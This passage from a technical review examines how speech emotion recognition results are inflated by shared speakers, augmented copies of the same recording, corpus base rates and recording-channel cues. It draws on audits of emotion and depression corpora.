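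Some recent papers omit the information needed to check for this. In *EmoAugNet*, Paul, Saha and Hossain (2025) made ten samples from each recording and reported 96.75% accuracy on seven emotions in IEMOCAP. They do not state how they divided the speakers or whether they split the data before augmenting it. If they split it afterwards, nearly every test clip would have had another version of the same recording in the training set. For comparison, the best speaker-independent result in the review by Antoniou and colleagues was 81.6% on four emotions.

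Normalisation rescales a feature to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. The choice of clips used to calculate the original average and standard deviation can affect test results. *Emotion Recognition from Speech Using Wav2vec 2.0 Embeddings* (Pepino, Riera and Ferrer, 2021) compared two methods, keeping the test speakers out of training. One used statistics from the training data only, while the other normalised each speaker's clips, including those of test speakers, with that speaker's own statistics. Recall averaged across classes was 75.7% with training statistics and 84.3% with speaker statistics on RAVDESS, and 65.8% and 67.2% respectively on IEMOCAP.

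In the example above, this method would subtract Lena's average of 235 Hz. Her neutral clips would then be 35 Hz below zero and her angry clips 35 Hz above, so the rule "above the speaker's average means angry" would work for all three actors. The method does not use Lena's labels, but 235 Hz is the midpoint between the two moods only because half of her clips are angry. If a customer is furious for a whole telephone call, the average is high and every sentence looks ordinary. The balance of emotions within each RAVDESS actor may be one reason for the larger gain there. Pepino and colleagues also suggest that, because the words vary so little, not much besides emotion varies once the speaker's influence is removed.

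Baah-Mensah and Owusu class this as leakage, and they are right for a system used by unfamiliar speakers. Pepino and colleagues reported both figures and noted that the lower one requires fewer assumptions about the available data. But an assistant used by the same person for months could legitimately compute such an average. *Audio2Face-3D* (2025), on a system that animates digital faces from speech, describes two ways of adapting to a user. Pairing each clip with one neutral clip from the same person improved accuracy for that person, and fine-tuning on one to three labelled clips per emotion improved it further. *Few-shot Personalization via In-Context Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) covers other methods that collect a few utterances from the user in advance. For such systems, a test with familiar speakers is the relevant one, as long as it contains no copies of training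 clips.

### The 2026 audit

In October 2026, Baah-Mensah and Owusu measured how much seven model configurations from five papers depend on familiar speakers. The configurations were the frozen wav2vec 2.0 encoder with a small network used by Pepino and colleagues; EmoFormer; three networks by Ahmed and colleagues; a recurrent network by Li, Liu and colleagues (2021); and a vision transformer by Kumar, Maharana and colleagues (2023). The three networks by Ahmed and colleagues share a convolutional base. A is the base alone, while B and C each add a recurrent layer, which processes features in sequence.

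They trained each configuration in two conditions. In the control condition, they split the data randomly, so the same speakers appeared in training, validation and test, and they repeated the run with three random seeds, or five for wav2vec 2.0. In the strict condition, no speaker appeared in more than one set, and they computed the normalisation statistics from the training data alone. They rotated the test speakers until each had been tested once: four at a time on RAVDESS, one at a time on EMO-DB and SAVEE, and a fifth of the speakers at a time on EARS, where they tested only EmoFormer.

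The control runs often came close to the published figures. EmoFormer reached 80.4% on EARS, against a published 83%, and the three networks by Ahmed and colleagues averaged 92.2% on EMO-DB, against a published 91.9%. But on RAVDESS the same three networks averaged 83.3%, against a published 94.0%. Baah-Mensah and Owusu attributed this gap to training settings that the original paper did not specify.

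Accuracy fell in every case when the speakers were new, by between 6.9 and 63.1 percentage points. These are nine of the 22 comparisons:

| Configuration | Corpus | Altered copies added? | Shared speakers | New speakers | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed A | SAVEE | Yes | 88.1% | 25.0% | 63.1 |
| Ahmed A | RAVDESS | Yes | 84.7% | 36.9% | 47.8 |
| EmoFormer | RAVDESS | Yes | 91.5% | 55.2% | 36.3 |
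| EmoFormer | EARS | Yes | 80.4% | 49.6% | 30.9 |
| Recurrent network (Li) | SAVEE | No | 64.4% | 33.0% | 31.4 |
| Frozen wav2vec 2.0 | SAVEE | No | 84.4% | 58.8% | 25.7 |
| Frozen wav2vec 2.0 | RAVDESS | No | 84.7% | 70.8% | 14.0 |
| Vision transformer (Kumar) | EMO-DB | No | 61.7% | 53.4% | 8.3 |
| Frozen wav2vec 2.0 | EMO-DB | No | 96.8% | 89.9% | 6.9 |

Baah-Mensah and Owusu point out that a small drop can also mean that a model learned little to begin with. The vision transformer dropped only 8.3 points on EMO-DB, but it had never scored above 62% on any corpus. Wav2vec 2.0 dropped even less and started from a much higher score.

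The range of 6.9 to 63.1 applies to the full sets of seven or eight emotions. Baah-Mensah and Owusu also ran two configurations on four emotions from EMO-DB, as the original papers had done. The vision transformer then scored 80.4% with shared speakers and 77.4% with new ones, a loss of 3.0 points. The recurrent network fell from 88.2% to 81.3%, but its result with new speakers had a standard deviation of 14.2 points across test speakers, much as the example of Lena would suggest.

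They conclude from these results that "a substantial majority of published SER performance on acted corpora" comes from speaker recognition rather than emotion recognition, but the evidence supports a weaker claim.

### What the losses measure

Speaker recognition alone cannot produce these scores. A classifier that knew only who was speaking would score 13.3% on RAVDESS and 25% on SAVEE, no better than always giving the most common label. The released version of EMO-DB is less balanced, but nothing in its design ties a person to an emotion. To reach 85% or 90%, a network must also use something in the audio that changes with the emotion. Baah-Mensah and Owusu also suspect that networks learn actor-specific mappings, which is a more plausible mechanism.

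Even if shared speakers accounted for the whole of every loss, "a substantial majority" would be too strong. A fair calculation starts from chance. Take the UAR in the control condition, subtract the chance level, and ask how much of the remainder disappears with new speakers:

$$\text{share lost} = \frac{\mathrm{UAR}_{\text{shared}}-\mathrm{UAR}_{\text{new}}}{\mathrm{UAR}_{\text{shared}}-1/K}.$$

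For Ahmed A on SAVEE, this share is (87.4 − 21.1)/(87.4 − 14.3), or 91%. It is 47% for EmoFormer on EARS and 13% for wav2vec 2.0 on EMO-DB. The share exceeds one half in 12 of the 22 comparisons. Nine of those 12 involve the three closely related networks by Ahmed and colleagues, and the other three are all on SAVEE.

Holding out speakers also depletes the training set most on SAVEE. The audit's text reports three training speakers, but the corpus has only four men, and the protocol reserves one for testing and another for validation, which leaves two. The control condition trains on all four. Two speakers give a network little basis for learning which differences between voices matter, even if it doesn't rely on shortcuts. They also provide only 240 training clips before augmentation. All seven configurations had their largest drop in performance on SAVEE.

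The altered copies are a second confound, and probably a bigger one. Baah-Mensah and Owusu write that the conditions differ only in how they divide the speakers, but they later explain that the strict condition augments only the training clips and tests on clean recordings, whereas the control condition splits the augmented corpus, as the original papers did. Clean recordings are if anything easier to classify than noisy ones, so testing on them probably does not lower the strict scores directly. But for EmoFormer and the three networks by Ahmed and colleagues, moving to new speakers also removes nearly all other versions of the test clips from the training set, so the drop in their scores combines the two effects.

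| Corpus | Training speakers in the strict condition | Loss with altered copies (points) | Loss without altered copies (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVDESS | 19 of 24 | 36.3–47.8 | 13.9–22.0 |
| EMO-DB | 8 of 10 | 29.2–39.3 | 6.9–19.1 |
| SAVEE | 2 of 4 | 54.8–63.1 | 21.7–31.4 |

On each corpus, every loss with altered copies is greater than every loss without them. The copies may not explain the whole difference, since the networks also differ in design and one of those without copies uses a pre-trained encoder. Still, this pattern would be expected if siblings caused much of the loss.

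EmoFormer's developers reported an average recall of 41% on EARS without augmentation, even though training and test shared speakers. Baah-Mensah and Owusu measured 49.6% with augmentation confined to the training set and entirely new speakers in the test set. These figures come from different implementations, and the unaugmented network had less training data. Still, familiar voices alone clearly did not bring EmoFormer to 80%, and the siblings were essential to that result.

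A third condition, in which the original recordings are split at random and only the training part is then augmented, would show how many of the points lost by the augmented models reflect speaker-specific rules. The training and test sets would share speakers but not versions of the same recording. On RAVDESS, the two takes of each line would also have to stay on the same side of the split. Baah-Mensah and Owusu did not run this test, so that number is unknown. The best available estimate comes from the models trained without augmented copies, which lost 7 to 22 points on RAVDESS and EMO-DB. Even in those models, second takes and the smaller number of training speakers may account for part of the loss.

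Baah-Mensah and Owusu suggest that wav2vec 2.0 held up well because pre-training had removed most information about the speaker from its features, though they say this needs more testing. A result from HuBERT, a similar encoder, is evidence against this. In *Speaker Normalization for Self-supervised Speech Emotion Recognition*, Gat, Aronowitz and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on its frozen features to identify speakers among 1,251 celebrities, and it was right 60.7% of the time. A simpler explanation is that pre-trained features make emotion easier to find, so memorising individuals helps the small network on top less. The absence of altered copies must have helped too.

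### The same models under both protocols on IEMOCAP

Baah-Mensah and Owusu also say that no earlier study had measured how much a score drops on new speakers when the model and training method stay the same. At least two groups had done so on IEMOCAP. In *A Fine-tuned Wav2vec 2.0/HuBERT Benchmark For Speech Emotion Recognition*, Wang, Boumadane and Heba (2021) tested 14 fine-tuned versions of the two encoders, both on speakers heard in training and on new ones. Scores were 4.8 to 9.4 points lower on new speakers, 6.5 on average. Gat and colleagues made the same comparison with six versions of HuBERT and found drops of 2.3 to 6.8 points.

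Antoniou and colleagues list results from both groups in separate tables, one for each protocol. Both tables also include a system by Feng, Ueno and Kawahara (2020). The comparison below combines these results and adds one row from the paper by Gat and colleagues. All figures are plain accuracy.

| System | Shared speakers | New speakers | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gat and colleagues, best HuBERT model | 81.0% | 74.2% | 6.8 |
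| Gat and colleagues, basic HuBERT model | 71.2% | 68.9% | 2.3 |
| Wang and colleagues, best HuBERT model | 79.6% | 73.0% | 6.6 |
| Wang and colleagues, best wav2vec 2.0 model | 77.5% | 71.0% | 6.5 |
| Feng and colleagues | 75.5% | 68.6% | 6.9 |

Gat and colleagues' best model was given extra training meant to remove speaker information, but it still scored 6.8 points higher on familiar speakers than on unfamiliar ones.

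The rows are not perfectly comparable because researchers split the data differently. Gat and colleagues used one random split for shared speakers and five folds for new ones, each leaving out one of the five pairs of actors. Wang and colleagues averaged over five random splits for shared speakers but used ten folds for new ones, each with one speaker for testing and another for validation. The review by Antoniou and colleagues lists five folds for shared speakers for both papers, which matches neither paper's own description. It lists Feng and colleagues with five folds for shared speakers and ten for new ones.

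Using more folds usually leaves more training data in each. One model in the review, by Zou, Si and colleagues (2022), scored 69.8% with five speaker-independent folds and 71.6% with ten. Using ten folds only for the new speakers may therefore make the drop in score look a point or two smaller than it is. Testing one actor at a time can also leave the other actor's side of the same conversation in the training set. *EMO-SUPERB* (2024), a benchmark with fixed partitions, avoids this by keeping pairs of actors together, with three pairs for training, one for development and one for testing.

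A random split of IEMOCAP leaks information from shared conversations as well as from speakers' voices. *Two-stage dimensional emotion recognition by fusing predictions of acoustic and text networks* (2022) compared the two protocols using models that received only the words, with no audio. The results still differed significantly between protocols for all but one set of features on IEMOCAP, and for every set on a second corpus. Some of the performance drop on IEMOCAP may therefore be due to topics and phrasing rather than voices.

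A loss of about 7 points is close to what wav2vec 2.0 lost on EMO-DB in the audit and much smaller than the losses of the augmented networks, but it can still change which model looks better. Wang and colleagues fully fine-tuned the base and large versions of wav2vec 2.0 after both had learned to transcribe speech. The base version scored slightly higher when the training and test sets shared speakers (73.6% against 73.0%), but the large version was well ahead on new speakers (68.2% against 64.2%). A developer who relied on the overlapping split would have picked the wrong model for an application whose users are not in the training data.

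Given these earlier comparisons, the audit is new mainly in applying one strict protocol to several published models on acted corpora. The comparisons also suggest that the harm is more moderate, with reported losses of about 2 to 14 points for models built on pre-trained encoders, with no altered copies and at least eight training speakers.

### Labels that follow the speaker

Recognising the speaker helps a classifier much more when each person has a single label. In depression detection, for example, everything someone says in an interview carries the same diagnosis. A classifier that recognises a voice from training can repeat that person's label even if the new clip contains no evidence of depression.

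Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* using DAIC-WOZ, a collection of clinical interviews with 189 people, 56 of whom met the threshold for depression on a questionnaire. They cut the interviews into 6,545 segments, set aside 38 people, and split each of those people's segments in half. One half, 714 segments in total, was the test set for every experiment. The other half was used for training only in the overlapping condition, where it replaced 714 segments from other people so that both training sets had 5,117 segments.

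This design removes two of the weaknesses in the emotion audit because both conditions use the same test clips and equally large training sets. A fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 model reached 97.7% accuracy when its training data included the test speakers and 58.7% when it did not. If the test group had the same mix of labels as the whole collection, always answering "not depressed" would be right about 70% of the time, which is better than the model did on new speakers.

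Yeh and colleagues also measured how well the models could identify the 38 speakers in the overlapping condition, where chance is 2.6%. The fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 model identified the speaker in 91.0% of segments. A model with a frozen wav2vec 2.0 encoder did so in 95.9%, so such encoders probably retain information about the speaker. A third model, which combined a multilingual encoder with hand-designed features, identified the speaker in only 4.6% of segments after fine-tuning. Its depression accuracy rose by 8 points when speakers overlapped, from 58.7% to 67.0%, compared with 39 points for the fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 model.

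That pattern fits models using speaker identity as a shortcut, although the comparison covers only a few models. Each person gave one interview, so the added training segments share the test segments' room, microphone and conversation as well as the voice. Yeh and colleagues attribute the whole difference to speaker overlap, but separating the effect of the voice from that of the recording session would require a second interview on another day. Either cue would fail on a new patient. Both could also mislead a clinic that records the same patient again after recovery, because the voice would match the training data but the correct label would have changed.

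In natural emotional speech, the speaker's identity is more closely tied to the label than in RAVDESS, but less closely than in the depression interviews. People such as podcast hosts don't express anger, sadness and happiness equally often, so a person's usual mood can be a clue to the label. Albanie, Nagrani and colleagues (2018) presented their EmoVoxCeleb dataset in *Emotion Recognition in Speech using Cross-Modal Transfer in the Wild*. It consists of interviews with 1,251 celebrities and has no human emotion labels. A network that reads facial expressions produced labels from the video, and a second network learned to predict them from the voice. Albanie and colleagues warned that if a celebrity tends to show the same emotions throughout an interview, the second network could match the labels by recognising the celebrity.

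Albanie and colleagues checked whether the network relied on speaker identity by keeping some celebrities out of training entirely and holding back some clips of the familiar ones. The average AUC across emotions was 0.71 for familiar voices and 0.69 for new ones, which they took as some reassurance that identity played little part. The number of speakers probably helped, since memorising over a thousand people is harder than memorising four and is useful less often. But the check is a little weaker than it appears, because they chose the final version of the network by its performance on the new voices. That choice favours the score for new voices and may have narrowed the difference.

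## Corpus identity and recording channel

Speaker-independent splits keep the test speakers out of the training set, but the test and training clips still have much in common. In RAVDESS, for example, both come from the same Toronto studio and have the same mix of emotions. This matters most when researchers pool several corpora, which they often do because most emotion corpora are small. *Synergistic 1D-CNN-LSTM Framework for Enhanced Speech Emotion Recognition Using Multi-Dataset Fusion*, for instance, merged RAVDESS and SAVEE with two other acted corpora, CREMA-D and TESS, and reported an accuracy of 99.13%. CREMA-D supplies 7,442 of the roughly 12,000 speech clips in the four corpora, and none of its clips are labelled "surprise". A classifier that recognised CREMA-D could therefore rule out surprise for about 61% of the clips in such a pool.

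### Different base rates

Suppose researchers pool corpus A, which has 100 clips, 50 of them angry, with corpus B, which has 100 clips, 10 of them angry. They keep the test speakers out of training, and both sets have these same proportions. One test clip has a voice that is three times as typical of angry clips as of other clips. By Bayes' rule, the odds that this clip is angry are three times the odds for its corpus:

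$$3 \times \frac{50}{50} = 3 \ \text{ in A}, \qquad 3 \times \frac{10}{90} = \frac{1}{3} \ \text{ in B}.$$

The probability of anger is 75% if the clip comes from corpus A and 25% if it comes from corpus B. A classifier that can tell the corpora apart will therefore score best on the pooled test set if it gives the same voice opposite labels depending on the corpus. There is no particular reason to expect either threshold to be right for a third corpus.

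The corpus-only AUC of Polak and colleagues shows how much the base rates are worth by themselves, and with two corpora it reduces to a simple formula. Draw one angry clip and one other clip at random from the pool, and let the predictor score each by the share of angry clips in its corpus. Let $a$ be the share of all angry clips that come from A, and $b$ the share of all other clips that come from A. The predictor ranks the pair correctly if the angry clip is from A and the other from B, which has probability $a(1-b)$. If both clips come from the same corpus, their scores tie and the pair counts half. Hence

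$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{corpus}} = a(1-b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[ab + (1-a)(1-b)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-b).$$

With more than two corpora, adding up the same pairs gives the general formula stated earlier.

In the example, 50 of the 60 angry clips and 50 of the 140 other clips come from A, so the AUC is $0.5 + 0.5(0.833 - 0.357)$, or about 0.74. Counting pairs gives the same answer. Of the 60 × 140 = 8,400 pairs, the predictor ranks 4,500 correctly and 500 wrongly, and 3,400 tie.

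Plain accuracy would not reveal the use of this cue. A classifier that answers "angry" for every clip from A and "not angry" for every clip from B gets 140 of 200 clips right, or 70%, the same as one that always answers "not angry". But its UAR is 73.8%, compared with 50% for the constant answer. Because UAR averages recall over classes, a classifier gains nothing by always choosing the common label, but it can still score higher by predicting the rare label for the corpus that has more of it.

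If A and B had the same share of angry clips, $a$ would equal $b$ and the corpus-only AUC would be 0.5. The cue comes from the difference between the base rates, so pooling two badly unbalanced corpora doesn't create it if both have the same share of angry clips.

### Labels that only one corpus has

In the extreme case, a label appears in only one corpus. *A cross-corpus study on speech emotion recognition* (Milner, Jalal and colleagues, 2022) counted the labels in several English corpora, including eNTERFACE, an acted corpus of short English sentences spoken by 43 people from many countries.

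| Label | eNTERFACE | RAVDESS | IEMOCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 212 | 192 | 595 |
| Sadness | 215 | 192 | 1,084 |
| Anger | 215 | 192 | 1,103 |
| Surprise | 215 | 192 | 107 |
| Disgust | 215 | 192 | 2 |
| Fear | 215 | 192 | 40 |
| Neutral | 0 | 96 | 1,708 |
| Calm | 0 | 192 | 0 |
| Frustration | 0 | 0 | 1,849 |
| Excitement | 0 | 0 | 1,041 |

If RAVDESS and IEMOCAP are pooled with every label kept, all the "calm" clips come from RAVDESS, and the corpus-only AUC for telling them from all other clips is 0.93. Corpus identity is even more useful for separating calm from neutral speech, which sound so alike that RAVDESS accepted either answer from its listeners. A classifier that called every RAVDESS clip in these two classes "calm" and every IEMOCAP clip "neutral" would label all the calm clips and 1,708 of the 1,804 neutral ones correctly. Its UAR on the two classes would be 97.3%,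 without using any difference between calm and neutral voices.

Many researchers avoid this by merging the two labels, as in *Investigating the Impact of Word Informativeness on Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025). Milner and colleagues instead kept only the six emotions from happiness to fear. That removes the labels that appear in only one corpus, but the base rates still differ between corpora. Within these six classes, two of IEMOCAP's 2,931 clips are labelled disgust, compared with a sixth of the clips in RAVDESS and in eNTERFACE. When the three corpora are pooled, corpus identity alone predicts disgust with an AUC of 0.79 and anger with an AUC of 0.63.

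The same counts also give a baseline for UAR, the score that most SER papers report. Labeling every IEMOCAP clip "anger" and every clip from the other two corpora "disgust" correctly classifies 73.0% of the angry clips, 99.5% of the disgusted ones and none of the rest. The resulting UAR is 28.8%, compared with 16.7% by chance for six classes. If only eNTERFACE and RAVDESS were pooled, corpus identity would be almost no help in predicting emotion, because both have nearly equal numbers of clips for each of the six emotions.

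These calculations show what a classifier could gain by recognising the corpus. Experiments are needed to show whether real classifiers recognise it and whether they use that information. The most thorough experiments concern depression.

### An audit of five depression corpora

Polak and colleagues ran such a test on their five pooled depression corpora, which had a corpus-only AUC of 0.697. They trained logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on six sets of features. One was eGeMAPS, a standard set of 88 hand-designed acoustic measurements, and the other five came from frozen pre-trained encoders. In the pooled condition, all five corpora supplied speakers for both training and testing, but no speaker appeared in both sets. In the other condition, they held out one whole corpus at a time for testing.

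| Features | AUC, new corpus | AUC, pooled corpora | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R | 0.434 | 0.725 | 0.291 |
| mHuBERT-147 | 0.461 | 0.681 | 0.220 |
| WavLM-Base+ | 0.472 | 0.680 | 0.209 |
| WavLM-Base | 0.467 | 0.675 | 0.208 |
| HuBERT | 0.456 | 0.665 | 0.208 |
| eGeMAPS | 0.475 | 0.629 | 0.154 |

Guessing scores 0.5, so none of the classifiers showed any useful ability on a new corpus. In the pooled condition, five of the six did worse than the corpus-only predictor, which uses no audio. XLS-R, an encoder trained on many languages, had the highest pooled score and the lowest score on new corpora.

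The features contained enough information to exploit the base rates, since Polak and colleagues' probes had identified the corpus for at least 97.5% of speakers. When they removed the largest corpus to check whether the result depended on it, accuracy on the other four was 99.5% to 100%. They had already scaled every recording to the same loudness, so volume differences cannot explain this. Language might explain much of it, though, because the pool contained one English, one Italian and three Mandarin corpora. The tasks also differed, ranging from reading a passage aloud to a clinical interview.

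To test whether classifiers could use the base rates, the team shuffled the depression labels among the speakers within each corpus. This removed any link between voice and label within a corpus but preserved each corpus's share of speakers labeled depressed. If classifiers ignored the corpus, pooling would no longer give them an advantage over testing on a new corpus. The team repeated the shuffle 200 times and averaged the results over four encoders.

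| Corpora in the pool | Speakers | Corpus-only AUC | Gap after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three in Mandarin | 337 | 0.567 | 0.003 |
| The same plus the English corpus | 478 | 0.621 | 0.023 |
| The same plus the Italian corpus | 590 | 0.697 | 0.060 |

The gap grew as the base rates diverged, which is expected if the classifier exploits them. Three overlapping pools are too few to show how the gap depends on the corpus-only AUC, and Polak and colleagues did not fit a curve.

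Removing speakers until about 19% were depressed in every corpus nearly closed the WavLM-Base gap and lowered the corpus-only AUC to 0.501. In a separate analysis, the same step changed the eGeMAPS gap from 0.113 to −0.032, with an interval that includes zero (−0.106 to 0.042). The eGeMAPS gap was still 0.102 in the control sample, which was almost the same size but kept the original base rates. Reweighting training speakers instead of removing any roughly halved the eGeMAPS gap but barely changed the WavLM-Base gap.

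The shuffling and equalisation results both indicate that base rates matter, but they differ on the size of the effect. Base rates alone produced a gap of 0.060 after shuffling, while equalising them reduced the WavLM-Base gap by 0.183. Part of the difference may come from the control, which matched the number of speakers but not the number of depressed speakers. The control sample had about 116 depressed speakers and the equalised sample only about 86, so the classifier trained on the equalised sample also had fewer examples of depression to learn from. Polak and colleagues also weighted the training data differently in the pooled and new-corpus conditions, and they warn against treating the gap as a precise measure of the shortcut. For the same reason, subtracting the corpus-only AUC from a classifier's AUC does not give a measure of the classifier's skill.

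### The missing audit for emotion

Depression corpora are a useful model for emotion corpora, but detecting depression is a different task. A depression label applies to a person and often comes from a questionnaire, while an emotion label applies to a few seconds of speech. Polak and colleagues used a corpus probe, shuffled labels and equalised base rates on the same pool of depression data. No published study seems to have done the same for emotion.

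The closest evidence is a plot in Abdelwahab and Busso's *Domain Adversarial for Acoustic Emotion Recognition* (2018). They trained a network to predict arousal from IEMOCAP clips, then plotted its internal features for clips from IEMOCAP and MSP-Podcast using t-SNE, which draws a two-dimensional map with similar clips close together. Large regions of the map contained clips from only one corpus, even though normalising the features of each corpus separately had removed differences in the average level and spread of any single feature. However, a t-SNE map can make groups look more separate than they are, and it gives no accuracy to compare with the 97.5% for depression.

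Abdelwahab and Busso also trained a corpus classifier on the internal features of a second version of the network, as part of a method for making those features less specific to a corpus. Milner and colleagues later used the same method. Both teams report its effect on emotion recognition, but not the corpus classifier's accuracy. *Exploring cross-dataset generalization of Speech Emotion Recognition models* starts from an earlier finding that large pre-trained models can give "fragmented class representations", and aims for representations that do not depend on the corpus. This suggests that clips of one emotion tend to form separate groups for separate corpora. *Domain mismatch and data augmentation in speech emotion recognition*, which uses an audio network called CNN14, describes signs of an acoustic gap between emotion datasets.

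A probe could very likely tell IEMOCAP from RAVDESS, because IEMOCAP contains conversations and RAVDESS contains only two sentences. Nobody has measured how much emotion classifiers use corpus identity. The shuffling test could measure this with little change. Someone could pool eNTERFACE, RAVDESS and IEMOCAP, shuffle the six emotion labels within each corpus, and train a classifier on the shuffled labels. A classifier that ignored corpus identity would have a UAR near 16.7%, while one that relied on it fully could reach about 28.8%.

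### What a channel leaves in a clip

A probe can recognise a corpus by its language, its sentences or its style of acting. It may also recognise the recording channel, meaning everything between the speaker's mouth and the stored file: the room, the microphone, the background noise and any compression. If $s$ is the voice, $h$ the combined effect of room and microphone, and $n$ the noise, the recorded signal is approximately

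$$x(t) = (s * h)(t) + n(t),$$

where the asterisk stands for convolution, the operation that adds echoes and colours the sound. When there is little noise, this becomes a sum on a logarithmic scale:

$$\log|X(f,t)| \approx \log|S(f,t)| + \log|H(f)|.$$

The voice $S$ changes from moment to moment, but the channel $H$ adds the same amount at a given frequency $f$ throughout the clip. A microphone that weakens low frequencies weakens them in every frame, so the effect remains when software averages the frames into one description of the clip. Many speech systems remove a constant $H$ by subtracting the clip's average at each frequency. This also removes the average spectrum of the voice, which may carry information about emotion, and it does not remove noise. In a pause, $s$ is zero and only the noise and the last echoes remain.

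In a corpus with a single channel, such as RAVDESS, $H$ is the same for every emotion, so a classifier trained only on that corpus cannot use it to predict the label. The channel can become a shortcut only when it is correlated with the label. When researchers pool corpora, this correlation arises because emotions occur at different rates in each corpus. Within one corpus, it has to come from the recording process.

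### Links within a single corpus

The order of recording could link the channel to the emotion label. For *EmoTale* (2025), an acted corpus in Danish, each participant performed all five sentences in one emotion before moving on to the next. If a clip-on microphone slipped or a ventilation system started up halfway through the session, the emotions recorded before and after would also differ in sound quality or background noise. A classifier could use this difference on new speakers only if it followed the same pattern for many speakers, for example if the team always recorded anger last. Shuffling the recording order for each speaker would prevent this with little extra effort.

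Recording level can also vary with emotion. *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (Wongpithayadisai, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues, 2025) describes recording 200 actors in pairs, in scripted sentences and improvised scenes. The angry actors were often much louder than the sad ones, so the team asked both actors to speak up and adjusted the microphones' amplification until the levels were similar, which added noise. Later, software scaled every utterance to the same average level.

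Scaling clips to equal loudness can turn a difference in loudness into a difference in noise. Suppose an angry voice is 40 decibels above the room's background hiss and a sad voice is 20 decibels above it. To match the two clips, the software has to amplify the sad one by 20 decibels, which also raises its hiss. A classifier could then label both clips from the hiss alone. The hiss would indirectly measure how loudly each person spoke in that room, but it would be misleading in a quieter room or if a sad speaker stood close to the microphone.

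An actor's microphone can also pick up the other actor's voice. Wongpithayadisai and colleagues report that an angry actor's voice could leak into the sad actor's microphone. IEMOCAP has the same problem. According to *Emotion Recognition From Speech With Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017), its two microphones were close enough together to capture both voices, and the actors' utterances overlap about 9% of the time. Faint shouting behind a quiet voice might then predict "sadness" because the scenario paired a sad character with an angry one. A classifier that learned this cue would be learning about the corpus's scenes rather than how sad people sound.

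All three links are plausible, but none of these teams measured whether a classifier exploited one.

### Listening to the silence

The simplest way to look for channel cues is to remove the speech and test whether a classifier can still predict the label from the pauses. If it can, the recordings contain a cue unrelated to the words or the voice. Researchers have run this test for several medical conditions. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) reports that a classifier detected Alzheimer's disease with 87.6% accuracy from the silent parts of recordings in the Pitt corpus. The same approach scored about 50% on silence from a Mandarin dataset.

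In *All I Hear is Noise*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) extended the test to five clinical corpora. They used voice activity detection, software that finds the stretches containing speech, to remove the speech, then joined the remaining audio. They trained a classifier on about 80% of the speakers and tested it on the rest. The table gives weighted F1 scores, which average the F1 of each class in proportion to its size, for features from wav2vec 2.0.

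| Corpus | Task | Full recording | Silence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLASS | Recording site | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| TORGO | Dysarthria (a motor speech disorder) | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| DAIC | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.46 |

The UCLASS result is the most direct evidence about the recording channel. All the speakers in UCLASS stutter, so Jouaiti and Ma used the classifier to identify where each recording was made, and it could do so from the silence alone. After noise reduction, the score fell to 0.66 on silence but stayed at 0.85 on full recordings. The classifier therefore seems to have relied on background noise in the pauses and on some other trace of the site in the speech, which noise reduction did not remove.

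The evidence for the medical labels is more mixed. TORGO has only 15 speakers, so a fifth of them is three people. In DAIC, 24% of the participants were depressed, and always answering "not depressed" would give a weighted F1 of about 0.66. Classifiers using only the silence scored about the same with two sets of hand-designed features (0.67 and 0.66), but reached 0.74 with wav2vec 2.0. With all three sets of features, the first second of each DAIC recording gave the same score, to two decimal places, as the whole interview, and most of those first seconds contain no speech by the participant. The match may be a coincidence in a small test set, but it makes the DAIC figures harder to trust. In MDVR-KCL, one of the two Parkinson's corpora, removing the speech removed most of the classifier's ability.

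No silence-only test for channel cues seems to have been published for RAVDESS, IEMOCAP, MSP-Podcast or any other major emotion corpus. Silence can also carry legitimate information about emotion. *Deep Multilayer Perceptrons for Dimensional Speech Emotion Recognition* (2020) uses the proportion of silence in an utterance as a feature, on the reasoning that happy people pause less than sad people. *The Effect of Silence Feature in Dimensional Speech Emotion Recognition* (2020) examines the same idea on IEMOCAP. A silence-only test would therefore have to cut every sample of silence to the same length, so that the classifier could not use the amount of pausing. It would also have to exclude sighs, sobs and laughter, which a speech detector may classify as non-speech.

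It also matters whether the pauses are isolated before or after encoding. A pre-trained encoder computes its output for each moment from the whole clip, so its output during a pause can contain information about the words on either side. *Silence is Sweeter Than Speech* (2022) reports that HuBERT stores much of its information about the speaker at silent positions. Researchers who encode full clips and then select the pauses could therefore mistake traces of the speaker's voice for effects of the recording channel. Jouaiti and Ma avoided this by removing the speech from the waveform before computing any features.

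### The same task over Zoom

Wongpithayadisai and colleagues tested how an emotion recognition model performs when the recording channel changes. They recorded 80 of the 100 THAI-SER sessions in two rooms at a Bangkok university and the other 20 over Zoom, with the actors using their own equipment. They trained a fairly small network on the studio sessions only. To estimate its ordinary performance, they held out each of eight groups of studio sessions in turn, always testing on actors who were not in the training data. They then tested it on the Zoom sessions.

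| Task | Measure | New actors in the studio | New actors on Zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five emotions | Accuracy | 59.8% | 46.6% |
| Five emotions | UAR | 57.8% | 46.6% |
| Four emotions | Accuracy | 67.3% | 56.1% |
| Four emotions | UAR | 62.6% | 53.9% |

This is a cleaner comparison than a test on a different corpus because the language, the five labels, the scripted sentences and the labelling method were the same in the studio and Zoom recordings, and the actors were new in both. Each emotion's share of the recorded hours also differs by no more than three percentage points between the two conditions.

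This comparison still does not fully isolate the effect of the channel, because the Zoom actors improvised only five of the fifteen scenarios. However, the published results make it unlikely that harder scenes explain the fall. The first 20 studio sessions used the same five scenarios, and the two of the eight studio test groups that came from those sessions had an average UAR of 57.7% on five emotions, almost exactly the overall figure.

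More seriously, people may act differently on a video call. The studio actors sat three metres apart, while the Zoom actors had to react to a face on a screen, sometimes over a poor connection. One Zoom session lasted six hours and exhausted the actors, and the team postponed the rest. Some of the 11-point loss in UAR may therefore come from the performances rather than the sound.

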